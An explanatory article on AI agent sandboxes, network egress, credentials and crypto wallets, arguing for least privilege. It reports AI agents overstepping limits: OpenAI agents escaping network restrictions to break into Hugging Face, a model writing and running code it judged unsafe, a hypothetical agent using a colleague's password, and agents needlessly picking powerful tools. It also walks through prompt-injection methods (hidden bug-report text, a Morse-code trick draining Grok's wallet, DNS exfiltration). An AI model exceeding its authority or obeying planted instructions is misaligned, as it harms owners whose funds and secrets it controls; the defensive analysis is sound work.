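# Network access and sensitive credentials in AI agent sandboxes

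## Agent sandboxes, credentials and the meaning of excessive permission

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and running actions over many steps. Many agents, especially those that write software, act through a shell, a text interface for giving commands to an operating system. Shell commands can delete files, so developers often run them in an agent sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the harm they can do. The sandbox mainly protects the machine it runs on and does much less to protect things the agent can reach from inside by ordinary means. If the sandbox has an internet connection and holds the key to a cloud account or a crypto wallet, the agent can erase the account's data or spend the wallet's funds without breaking out. Whether an agent should have such permissions depends on what its task needs.

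### How an agent uses a shell

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. In the paper's account, a program around the model, called the runtime, assembles a list of messages containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions and the user's request. The model reads the list and produces text. If the text contains a shell command, the runtime extracts it, runs it and adds the output to the list. The model then reads the longer list and produces its next step. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps.

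The model only writes text. The runtime and the environment turn that text into action, so a limit placed there applies regardless of what the model writes. A rule in the model's standing instructions is weaker because, as Pirch and colleagues point out, only the model applies it and later text can override it.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default* that a model receives the user's request, tool outputs and file contents together and cannot reliably tell them apart. By default, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent. ("Ring 0" is the processor mode reserved for the core of an operating system.) They compared agents with 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found 65 missing, most of which were protections. A sandbox limits the agent's authority, but inside it, a command that came from a stranger's web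 page runs with the same authority as one that came from the user's request.

A shell can also do more than most other tools, because it runs any program in the environment, including programs the agent has just written. An application can inspect a command before it starts, but NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that once the command launches another program, the application can neither see nor control what that program does.

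### Containers and egress

The usual sandbox is a container, a group of processes with its own restricted view of files, processes and network. Linux containers rely mainly on two features of the kernel, the core program that manages the hardware and every other program. Namespaces give the processes their own process list, file tree and network interfaces, and a file outside that tree has no name they could use to open it. Control groups limit resources such as memory and processor time, so that a runaway command cannot use up what other programs need. All containers on a machine share its kernel, so they start quickly but provide weaker isolation than a virtual machine, which has its own kernel.

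A container hides what lies outside it, but anything the developer puts inside, such as a shared folder or a password, is as visible to the agent's commands as it would be on an ordinary computer. Protection therefore depends heavily on how the developer divides files and secrets between containers. *Agyn* (2026) presents an agent platform that runs the agent and its tool servers in separate containers with separate file systems. The platform puts secrets only in the container that needs them, never in the agent's.

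Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox. By default, common container software lets processes connect to any outside address, and agents have good uses for this, such as downloading code libraries, reading documentation and calling online services. But every request also sends data out. Even a request for a web page includes an address, and the agent chooses what goes into it, so it is hard to provide "read-only" internet access that lets an agent fetch data but not send it.

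### Credentials and where they sit

A credential is a secret that proves authority to a service. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort the credentials they found around agents into nine types. The most familiar are API keys, which a program sends with each request to an online service; OAuth tokens, which give a program defined access to part of a user's account, such as a Google or GitHub account; database passwords; and private keys used to log in to another machine. The list also includes crypto wallet keys. With most of these, the service checks only the secret, so a copy works as well as the original. Credentials differ in how much access they give and for how long. A token may cover one code repository for an hour, while an API key often covers a whole account until somebody cancels it.

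In an agent sandbox, credentials tend to sit in one of these places:

- **Environment variables.** The operating system hands these named values to a program when it starts, and by default each program passes them on to every program it launches. A key that the developer set for one tool thus reaches a test script the agent downloaded a minute ago.
- **Configuration files.** Project folders often contain a file of keys and passwords, and the command-line tools of cloud providers keep theirs in the user's home folder.
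- **Cloud roles.** A company can attach a role to a rented machine, and programs on that machine can then request short-lived keys from a local service. No stored key exists for anyone to find or remove, so developers easily forget that the permission is there.

Secrets also pass from these places into the model's message history, because the runtime returns a command's output to the model. Chen and colleagues examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent, and found 1,371 leaks caused by carelessness rather than malice. In 1,007 of them, a script printed the secret, typically in a debugging line that a programmer had never removed.

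### Crypto wallets

A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. It assigns funds to addresses. The owner of an address spends its funds with a private key, a very large secret number that determines the address. A wallet is a program or device that stores and uses private keys, and it contains no coins despite its name.

To make a payment, the wallet software writes a transaction stating the amount and the receiving address, then signs it by computing a short piece of data, the signature, from the transaction and the private key. Anyone can use the signature to check that the holder of the key approved exactly this transaction, but nobody can work out the key from it. Signing needs no network connection, but the software does need one to broadcast the signed transaction, which it sends to a computer on the network that passes it to others until it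 enters the shared record. Those computers check the signature and the balance, but not who ran the software or whether the owner wanted the payment. Once the payment is confirmed, ordinarily no one can reverse it.

Most wallets also give their owner a recovery phrase, usually 12 or 24 ordinary words, from which the software can regenerate the private keys. The phrase grants more permission than any single key, which controls only one account. Anyone who copies the phrase can spend from every account the wallet derives from it, including accounts the owner adds later.

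Each transaction has a fee, normally paid in the network's own currency, so an agent's wallet needs a small balance of that currency even if the agent only moves another token. Developers can test their software without real money by using a test network, a public copy of the blockchain with free tokens that have no market value. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, the same private key controls the same address on the test network and the real one, so a key created for testing becomes a valuable secret as soon as somebody sends real funds to its address.

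### Least privilege and excessive permission

The standard for judging permissions is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder proposed in their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Their main aim was to limit damage from accidents and errors, more than from attacks. They also noted that when something goes wrong, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

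Ordinary computers follow this principle poorly because they rely on ambient authority, which is permission that any code in an environment can use just by running there. When a program asks to open a file, the system decides based on which user started the program, so a game and a tax program started by the same person can usually read the same documents. Inherited environment variables and the cloud role work the same way in an agent sandbox. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can use the Amazon cloud credentials in its container to open stored data while processing code from an untrusted source.

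Goel describes an agent as a combination of a model, tools, an execution environment and the authority available to it, and says the risk comes from authority beyond the minimum the task requires. A permission is therefore excessive if the agent could finish its task without it.

Whether a permission is excessive depends on the task. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, gives the example of an assistant that summarises incoming email. The assistant has to read the mailbox, but permission to send mail is excessive and would allow a malicious message to make it forward the user's private correspondence to a stranger. If the same assistant's job were to answer customers, it would need permission to send.

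A wallet key can be wholly or partly excessive, depending on the agent's task. If a developer asks an agent to test payment software, a test network is enough, so a key to an account with real funds is excessive, however small the balance. An agent that buys data for its employer from sellers who accept only crypto needs some way to get real payments signed. But the private key would also let it send the company's entire balance to any address, which it doesn't need to do. That permission is partly necessary and partly excessive, and the excess can only be identified when someone specifies which recipients the agent may pay, how much, and until when.

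*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege is both more important and harder to achieve for agents than for other software, because people value agents for their flexibility, which tempts developers to grant many tools and credentials at the start. The paper would apply the principle to the choice of tools, whether the current step needs them, details such as the recipient and the amount, how much data returns to the model, and what the agent may pass on to a sub-agent. But tight permissions burden users if the agent must ask for every extension. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), users are then likely to approve broad increases just to get on with their work.

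Surplus permissions can do harm because agents often use them. The same paper cites a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Goel found the same tendency in a smaller experiment with one model, GPT-5.1, which used the shell in four of ten runs although simple file tools would have been enough.

### Excessive agency

OWASP's name for the wider problem is excessive agency. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces it to three causes:

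| Cause | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | The agent's tools can do things the task does not call for | A tool for reading documents can also delete them |
| Excessive permissions | The tools have more access to other systems than they need | A tool that only reads a database logs in with an account that can also change it |
| Excessive autonomy | High-impact actions go ahead without independent approval | The agent deletes a user's documents and nobody has to confirm |

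The email assistant has all of these problems, and each has its own remedy: a tool with no send function, a login that allows only reading, and a requirement that a person press "send". Any one of these remedies would stop the assistant from forwarding the correspondence.

OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, such as those that run shell commands. This advice is hard to apply to coding agents, because developers give them a shell for its open-endedness. A developer who keeps the shell has to limit what commands can reach and require approval for certain actions instead.

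Practitioners now see the problem as more urgent. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's August 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The ranking depends a good deal on expert judgement. Prompt injection is first, although it would not be in the top ten if the list were based only on the number of recorded incidents. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks become public, which is plausible but difficult to check.

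### How a permission turns into harm

Excessive permissions can lead to harm that no one intended, most simply when the agent makes a mistake. For example, it might misread an ambiguous request, invent a file name or address, or run the right command in the wrong folder.

Another is manipulation by an attacker, mainly through prompt injection, in which text planted in material the agent reads makes it follow the attacker's instructions. This works because the model receives everything in the single list of messages described above, where text from a web page looks much like text from the user. NVIDIA says attackers put such text in code repositories, their change histories and the replies of outside tools. In Goel's experiment, an agent without defences followed planted instructions in nine of ten runs. The experiment was small and its scenario was built to show the weakness, so it shows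 that the attack works but reveals little about how often it succeeds in practice. The attacker doesn't need a flaw in the software, because the agent carries out the instructions with permissions it already has.

Finally, an agent can decide to exceed its instructions. It understands the request and nobody has deceived it, but it takes an action the user didn't authorise because doing so would help it reach the goal. For instance, an agent whose own login fails might use a colleague's password that it came across in a file. Security analyses often omit this case. Goel assumes agents that are "benign but fallible", and Li and colleagues observe that agent products generally treat the model as a cooperative component, whereas an operating system assumes that any program it runs may be hostile.

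The routes differ in which permissions they put at risk. A mistake can affect anything the agent can reach, but is most likely to affect what the agent uses every day. An agent that oversteps will use any permission that helps with its task. An attacker looks for the most valuable permission in the sandbox, even if the task never needed it and the developer has forgotten it.

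## Why a shell, a network connection and a credential are riskier together

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to update a trading app and deploy a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) to a test network. The agent works through a shell in a container with an open internet connection. The developer has also put two credentials in the container, a token for the app's code repository and the private key to the developer's only wallet. The deployment script uses the private key for signing. The wallet holds $10,000 of real money.

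The task needs some of this. The agent has to run programs, download libraries, reach the test network and save its changes to the repository. It doesn't need the rest of the internet, and it doesn't need a key that can spend real funds. The case against leaving the surplus in place rests on four premises:

1. An agent will sometimes act wrongly.
2. A shell lets it carry out almost any action the environment allows.
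3. A network connection carries data out and instructions in.
4. A credential makes outside services obey.

If all four are true, the developer can lose everything the credentials control through a single wrong action, even though the sandbox works as designed.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

AI companies train their models to ignore planted instructions. If a model always ignored them, attackers would lose their main way of turning the agent against its owner, so the problem of agents sometimes acting wrongly may look temporary.

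So far, determined attackers have got past such defences. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series of posts on his website, summarises a test by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked each of 12 published defences repeatedly, adjusting the attack to what they observed. According to the originally published results, most of these defences stopped almost every attack. In the new test, attacks on most of them succeeded more than 90% of the time, and a group of 500 people competing for prize money defeated all the defences. The test dates from October 2025, so it doesn't measure today's models, but it shows that a low failure rate against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop attackers who adapt.

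*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several American universities, accepts that model-level defences can substantially reduce successful attacks but argues, for two reasons, that they should not be the only barrier. Requests in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model that has to infer what it may do will sometimes be wrong. Models are also fragile. The same request can lead to different actions on different runs, and an attacker can keep changing the input until one version works. The paper proposes that developers treat the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted program. A component outside the model, called a reference monitor, would check every action against a written policy before it happens.

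Using a second model to check the first is a weaker safeguard, because attackers can design input that gets past both. The second model can also make mistakes. Willison (2026) describes a demonstration in which a safety classifier allowed malware to start on an agent's machine, then blocked the agent's command to stop it.

Better training reduces the risk, but how much it helps depends on the number of attempts and what is at stake. If each attack has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most developers will face far fewer attempts, but one success is enough to empty the wallet. Training against planted instructions also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, such as running the deployment script with the real network selected.

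Some critics make the opposite objection, that capable agents will break out of any system built to confine them. They can point to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, with some safeguards disabled for internal training and evaluation, bypassed their network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker directed them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to incomplete enforcement, because a shared service for downloading software packages could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. This diagnosis is fair, but the paper admits that complete enforcement is hard to build. Because the container might fail, the trading app's developer has one more reason to keep the wallet key off the machine altogether.

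### What the shell, the network and the credentials add

An agent with a shell can act on a wrong decision in almost any way a program can. Many developers try to control this by keeping lists of harmless commands, but it is hard to know which commands are harmless. The coding agent Claude Code used to ask for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran one network-testing command without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out inside the address lookup that this command performs. A short list of fully understood commands would be safer, but the trading app's agent also has to run the app's tests, which can contain any code.

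The network connection carries data both ways. Documentation, search results and downloaded libraries bring in text and code from strangers, and any request can take data out. The project's files may already contain planted instructions, which cutting the connection wouldn't remove, but without a connection the attacker can't receive the results or send further instructions. A developer can instead allow only a few trusted destinations. How much this reduces the risk depends on what those destinations let people do. A site that accepts uploads from anyone can receive stolen data as well as legitimate work.

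Credentials let an agent act on systems outside its container. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may grant access to a system without establishing which actions its owner has authorised. Many services do set limits. A repository token may cover only one project, and the owner can usually undo a bad change using the project's history. But a cryptocurrency network will accept almost any transfer signed with a wallet key, because it checks only the signature and the balance.

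Goel describes how these weaknesses combine in a coding agent much like the one in the example. An attacker puts suggested commands in a project's introductory file, the agent runs them as part of its analysis, the commands inherit the credentials in the environment, and an outgoing request sends those credentials to the attacker. In his experiment, the undefended agent accessed secrets in environment variables in ten of ten runs, and scripts it ran sent secrets out in all of another ten.

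The table applies the argument to the trading app. "Credentials" means both the repository token and the wallet key.

| What the agent has | Worst outcome | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shell only | It ruins the copy of the app in the container, or adds a flaw that the developer later releases | The repository still has the original, and the developer can inspect the changes |
| Shell and network | It sends the app's source code to a stranger, or runs malware that attacks other computers | It has no authority over the repository or the wallet |
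| Shell and credentials | It signs a transfer of the $10,000, or copies the wallet key into a project file | No money moves unless the transfer or key leaves the container, for instance when the developer publishes the project |
| Network and credentials, without a shell | It misuses its fixed tools; a general payment tool could send the $10,000 to anyone | A tool that deploys only to the test network can't spend real funds |
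| All three | It sends the $10,000 to a stranger, leaks the key and puts malicious code in the repository | Nothing inside the container |

Removing one component doesn't always make the agent safe. Without a network, the agent can still sign a transfer that someone could later carry out of the container and submit. Without a shell, it can still empty a wallet through a payment tool. But with any two components, the developer can name a specific step or tool that the agent still needs to move the money. With all three, the agent can write any program it needs, use the key in it and send the result. If it also leaks the key, deleting the container doesn't protect the wallet, because the attacker can take later deposits too.

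### Two penetration tests

The same combination occurs in commercial products. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two authorised attacks that a team from IBM Research carried out on proprietary agent systems in 2025. The team wanted to know whether companies' stricter development and review had made these products safer than open-source agents.

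The first product helped fix bugs in projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. When a project's owner tagged a bug report, one or more agents studied the report and a copy of the code and suggested a fix, which other agents could then write. The testers worked on a separate copy of the system and had the product's source code, although they say a determined attacker could have learned much the same from outside. They considered attacks by a contributor, who could only view the code and submit reports, and by an owner, who could also change the code.

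A contributor's access was enough to take control of the container. The testers hid instructions in a bug report, using formatting that made them invisible on the web page but left them in the raw text that the agent read, so an owner could tag the report without seeing anything suspicious. The developers had restricted the shell to approved commands, but some of these had little-known features for starting other programs, so the testers could run whatever they liked. The container also let them open a connection to their own server, which they could use to control the container remotely. From there they reached internal storage that held copies of other projects using the assistant.

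The second product let customers build their own agents and give them tools written in Python. When the testers asked for code that would open a remote connection, the model identified it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The testers could also run code through a debugging screen that bypassed the model, so a better-trained model would not have stopped them. The container did not limit outgoing connections, and it held certificates and the addresses of internal services. It also kept data between sessions, which could have exposed one customer's files to another.

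The GitHub assistant's developers had assumed that an owner who tagged a report consented to everything the agent did next. They had also relied on existing monitoring, which raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service. The testers examined only two products and didn't choose them at random, so the results can't establish how common such weaknesses are. In both products, though, the ability to run arbitrary code was much more dangerous because the container could connect to the outside and held, or could reach, things worth stealing.

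### The Nx compromise

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for managing and building large software projects. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) reports that Nx is downloaded about four million times a week. According to Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, which cites the official advisory, the attackers used a flaw in the project's automated workflow to steal a publishing token. The token let them upload their own versions to npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, without changing the project's source code.

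The malicious code ran as soon as a developer installed the package. According to the advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025), it scanned the file system, collected credentials and posted them to GitHub in a repository under the victim's account. The malware also tried to start AI coding agents the victim had already installed, including Claude Code, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q, with their permission checks switched off. Snyk, a security company, found that the malware prompted these agents to search for wallet files, login keys and configuration files containing secrets. StepSecurity, another security company, calls this the first known case of malware using developers' own AI tools in this way.

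The repositories were public, so anyone could read what the malware had posted. Researchers at the security company Wiz counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of valid cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 leaked files, according to BeyondMachines. StepSecurity says that by 28 August attackers were using the leaked credentials in a second wave of attacks.

The agents weren't the source of the infection. The malware already ran with the victim's permissions and could have searched the disk without the agents, so the case is weak evidence of how readily agents follow text planted on a web page. It matters for the trading app mainly because updating an app often means installing new versions of its packages, and a package like this one would run in the same container as the wallet key. The developer could then lose the money even if the agent followed its user's instructions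 perfectly.

### Leaks and payments

The best-known warning about combining permissions concerns theft of secrets, which is also what happened in Nx. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can plant text that makes such an agent fetch the data and send it out. He gives the example of a single GitHub tool that could read public reports written by anyone, read private repositories and publish changes. He says companies usually fix such flaws in their own products by closing the route through which data leaves, but they can't do this for users who combine tools themselves.

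The trifecta covers theft of the wallet key, which is private data, but not a payment that the agent makes itself. If the developer moves the key to a separate service that signs whatever the agent requests, the agent has no secret to leak, but planted text can still make it request a transfer of $10,000. Willison acknowledged in November 2025 that the trifecta covers only data theft.

He was responding to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which includes actions as well as leaks. It would allow an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

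- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The trading app's agent has all three because it reads the open internet, holds a real wallet key and can send transactions. If the developer replaces that key with one that controls only test tokens and similarly limits the repository token, the agent will have little sensitive access and can still do its job.

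Willison liked the rule but disputed Meta's original claim that A and C together were "safe", because an agent can do harm by changing things even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the rule covers payments, because a funded wallet is a sensitive system whether or not the agent can see its key.

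The rule's larger gap is that it allows B (access to sensitive systems or private data) together with C (changing state or communicating externally). Under the rule, an agent that reads only trusted material can hold the real wallet key and send transactions. If it mistypes an address, the money is gone, with no attacker involved. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

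An older idea, the confused deputy, fits payments better. In the 1970s, a computing company called Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler could write to its own system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which the user couldn't change directly. The file was in the compiler's system folder, so the compiler was able to overwrite it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains that the compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file.

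The harm in this case was an action, and nothing leaked. The same would be true if text on a web page made the trading app's agent pay a stranger. The agent has authority over the wallet that the stranger lacks. The comparison fails when an attacker steals the key, because the attacker no longer needs a deputy, or when the agent makes a mistake on its own.

Hardy's remedy was to replace general authority with capabilities, which are references that identify one thing and grant permission to use it. The compiler would receive a capability for the statistics file from the company and another for the output file from the user. It could reach the billing file only if someone entitled to grant access had done so. A wallet capability might allow payments to one supplier, up to a set amount. A stranger's planted text could not then redirect the money to a new address, though the agent could still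 buy something unwanted from that supplier.

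## How a crypto wallet differs from other credentials

Anyone with an ordinary wallet key can send any amount in the wallet to any recipient. Other credentials can also be too broad, but they usually come from a company that can cancel them, limit their use or help repair the damage. The table shows what is typical for each type of credential, although services differ.

| Credential | Can the owner revoke it? | Can anyone reverse its effects? | Does an issuer cap or screen its use? | Can anyone identify the recipient? |
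|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet key | No. The owner can only move the funds to a new wallet | Ordinarily not, unless the recipient sends the money back | No | The address is public, but the name behind it usually isn't |
| API key | Yes, by deleting it at the service | Sometimes. Deleted data may return from a backup, but a sent message stays sent | Often. Many services limit requests or spending | Often. The service may have records of who used the key and for what |
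| Cloud role | Yes, though short-lived keys already issued may work until they expire | Sometimes. An administrator can shut down rented machines, but needs a backup to restore data | Partly. The administrator sets the role's permissions and the provider limits some resources | Often, if the administrator has switched on detailed records |
| Payment card | Yes, the bank can block it | Often, through a refund or a dispute | Yes, through a spending limit and fraud checks | Usually. The merchant has an account in its own name |

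If someone copies an API key, the owner can delete it and the copy stops working. A wallet's owner can't change the key to an existing address, because the key determines the address. If someone copies that key, the owner has to create a new wallet and move everything into it before the thief empties the old one.

Revoking a credential prevents further damage but doesn't undo past damage, so a revocable credential may still be dangerous. An API key for a crypto exchange, for example, may permit withdrawals. The owner can cancel the key and the exchange may hold back a suspicious withdrawal, but money that has left the exchange is as hard to recover as any other crypto payment. Misuse of a cloud role that can delete both a company's data and its backups could do more harm than the loss of most wallets. A wallet key is unusual because no issuer can cancel it, limit it or take a complaint.

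### Whether crypto creates new kinds of harm

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, go further. They argue that crypto lets AI agents cause kinds of harm that don't arise when agents use ordinary money, and they trace this to four properties of blockchains:

- **Sovereignty:** no bank or government stands between payer and recipient, so nobody can halt a payment or freeze an account.
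- **Immutability:** once the network has accepted a transaction or a smart contract's code, nobody can change or erase it.
- **Pseudonymity:** balances belong to addresses, not to named people.
- **Trustless transactions:** a smart contract can hold money and pay it out automatically when someone meets its conditions, so strangers can do business without trusting each other.

Marino and Juels illustrate the resulting harms with an agent whose owner tells it to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which keeps taking victims' money even after the agent has stopped running. Marino and Juels use the term "autonomy" for harm like this that is hard to stop or undo, which also includes simple errors such as a payment to the wrong address. "Anonymity" is harm that is hard to trace, because investigators can see the contract's address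 but may be unable to tell which agent created it, or whether it was created by an agent at all. "Automaticity" is the use of smart contracts to attract helpers. In the example, the agent bets on the deaths of politicians, then offers a bounty for killing them. The contract guarantees payment, so the killers don't have to trust the agent or know that it isn't human.

Marino and Juels concede that people have some control over crypto. Exchanges often have to check their customers' identities. A company that provides a custodial wallet keeps the user's private keys and can refuse a payment. Issuers of stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value, can sometimes freeze or confiscate them. Transactions are public, so investigators can follow them, and Ethereum has rolled back its record at least once. But Marino and Juels argue that users can often get around these controls, for example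 by using exchanges that barely check identities or mixers, which make payments harder to trace.

How much these controls would help the trading app's developer depends on what the wallet holds and how quickly somebody notices the loss. If the $10,000 is in a stablecoin, its issuer might freeze the stolen tokens, but only if someone persuades it to act before the thief exchanges them. If the money is in ether, Ethereum's own currency, there is no issuer, and the network won't reverse a theft as small as $10,000. A custodial wallet offers better protection because the company that runs it can refuse a payment before it happens, but it relies on an intermediary between the payer and the network, which blockchains were designed to avoid.

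Critics could say that these are familiar blockchain harms with a new cause. Marino and Juels reply that agents operate at scale, make errors, and may pursue harmful intermediate goals, such as raising money to do something worse. But that mostly shows that agents could make such harms more common or more severe. A person who mistypes an address loses the money too. The incidents that open the paper include a mistaken transfer and a theft, but none in which an agent recruited helpers through a smart contract. Hard-to-reverse losses have therefore already occurred, while harms from automaticity are still a prediction.

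### A mistake: Lobstar Wilde

On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, announced that he had given an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 of Solana's currency, SOL, and told it to make no mistakes. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the agent's goal was to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR, named after the agent, and sent 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet. The agent began sending small amounts of LOBSTAR to people who asked it for help on the social network X. One user asked for 4 SOL, worth roughly $300, saying his uncle needed treatment for tetanus. The agent sent him all its LOBSTAR, about 53 million tokens.

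According to SolanaFloor's summary of Pash's explanation, the agent's session crashed before the software could save information from the conversation. After the restart, the agent still had notes describing its personality and habits, but it had lost its record of the large gift of tokens it owned. It bought a small amount of LOBSTAR to give away, then checked its balance, which showed 52 million tokens. It treated them all as the tokens it had just bought and sent them. The story about the uncle may have been a trick, but the user had asked for only about $300, and the rest of the loss was the agent's mistake.

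Reports differ on how much the tokens were worth. SolanaFloor gives about $441,000 at the time of the transfer, and Marino and Juels, who have since updated their paper, give $450,000. Oramas (2026), in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, reports $250,000 when the agent sent them and more than $420,000 later, after the price rose. ForkLog also gives about $250,000 and quotes a post in which the agent mentioned "a quarter million dollars". The lower figure seems more likely at the time of the transfer, because the later price rise would explain the higher ones.

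The recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, which is 16% of the lower estimate and 9% of SolanaFloor's. The sale pushed the price down because there were too few buyers for that many tokens.

The gift from strangers also made the agent's permission more dangerous, although Pash hadn't decided to change anything. Anyone can send tokens to a wallet's address, so its worst-case loss (the most that can be lost before someone withdraws the permission) can grow while its settings stay the same. A cap on each payment would have prevented most of the loss in this case, however large the balance became.

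### Manipulation: AIxbt and Grok

In 2025, an attacker got AIxbt, a popular agent that held its own ether, to send them about $100,000 worth of it. Marino and Juels call this a command injection, which could mean either that the attacker fooled the model or that they interfered with the software that passed commands to it.

News reports describe a theft involving Grok, xAI's chatbot that answers posts on X, and Bankr, a crypto trading service. Bankr takes instructions in plain language, including in public posts that tag its account, Bankrbot. On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB, a token on the Base blockchain, from a wallet linked to Grok to an attacker.

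CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* describes how a public reply from Grok authorized a payment from its crypto wallet. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. Grok therefore had a wallet, although nobody at xAI managed it. The wallet held a Bankr membership token, which reportedly gave it wider transfer powers. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok translated it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot. The translation was an instruction to send DRB tokens, which Bankrbot treated as an order from the wallet's owner and carried out. CryptoSlate based this account on X posts and transaction records, but could not check the original message because it was no longer online.

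Accounts differ on where the membership token came from. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker sent it to the wallet, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* mentions the same claim. CryptoSlate says only that the attacker had found it in the wallet beforehand. If the attacker did send it, Bankr allowed a stranger to increase a wallet's powers by sending it a token.

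The attacker did not need the private key. Translating the message was ordinary chatbot work for Grok, and the serious error was that Bankr accepted anything Grok posted as proof of what the wallet's owner wanted. This is close to Hardy's confused deputy, because the attacker had no authority over the wallet but could use Grok's. That permission was also entirely unnecessary, since Grok could answer questions on X without a wallet.

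The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, estimates the amount taken at about $150,000 to $200,000. CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000, while BeInCrypto values the tokens at nearly $174,000 at the time of the transfer. Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, said 80% of the funds had come back. The remaining 20% was still under discussion with the DRB community.

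The DRB Task Force, a group from that community, disputed Bankr's account. It said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after members had obtained the attacker's personal details. If so, the victims recovered most of the money because the attacker's pseudonymity failed, which Marino and Juels concede sometimes happens. But no one could have counted on that, and the attacker had already moved the tokens to another wallet and sold them.

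An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok to stop people using one language model to send instructions to another. The developers left this protection out when they rewrote the agent. After the theft, they added a stronger block on Grok's account and pointed wallet owners to optional controls, including one that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X.

Blocking Grok does little about other accounts that might repeat a stranger's text. The optional control addresses the underlying problem more directly, but it helps only owners who switch it on, and nobody was looking after Grok's wallet. A default limit on recipients or amounts would have protected the wallet without anyone having to switch it on.

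### The breach of 14 Bankr wallets

On 19 May 2026, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets on its service. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reported that Bankr stopped transactions and promised to reimburse the victims. According to Bitcoinist, some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, and nobody had confirmed the total.

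Several reports presented this as another attack through Grok, relying on Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist, who described an exploit of the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. But The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* reproduces his original post, in which he credits the explanation to a reply from Bankrbot. That reply is weak evidence because the bot was describing an attack on its own service and might have confused it with a similar theft shortly before.

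Other evidence points to stolen private keys. Austen Allred, an entrepreneur who lost ether in the breach, said he had seen no sign of anyone else logging in to his Bankr account. Bitcoinist inferred that the attacker may have obtained the keys some other way. QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026), a newsletter from a company that checks smart contracts for flaws, also lists the breach under compromised keys. Bankr told victims to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check their computers for malware. This is the right advice after a key theft, but a company that didn't yet know the cause might also give it as a precaution.

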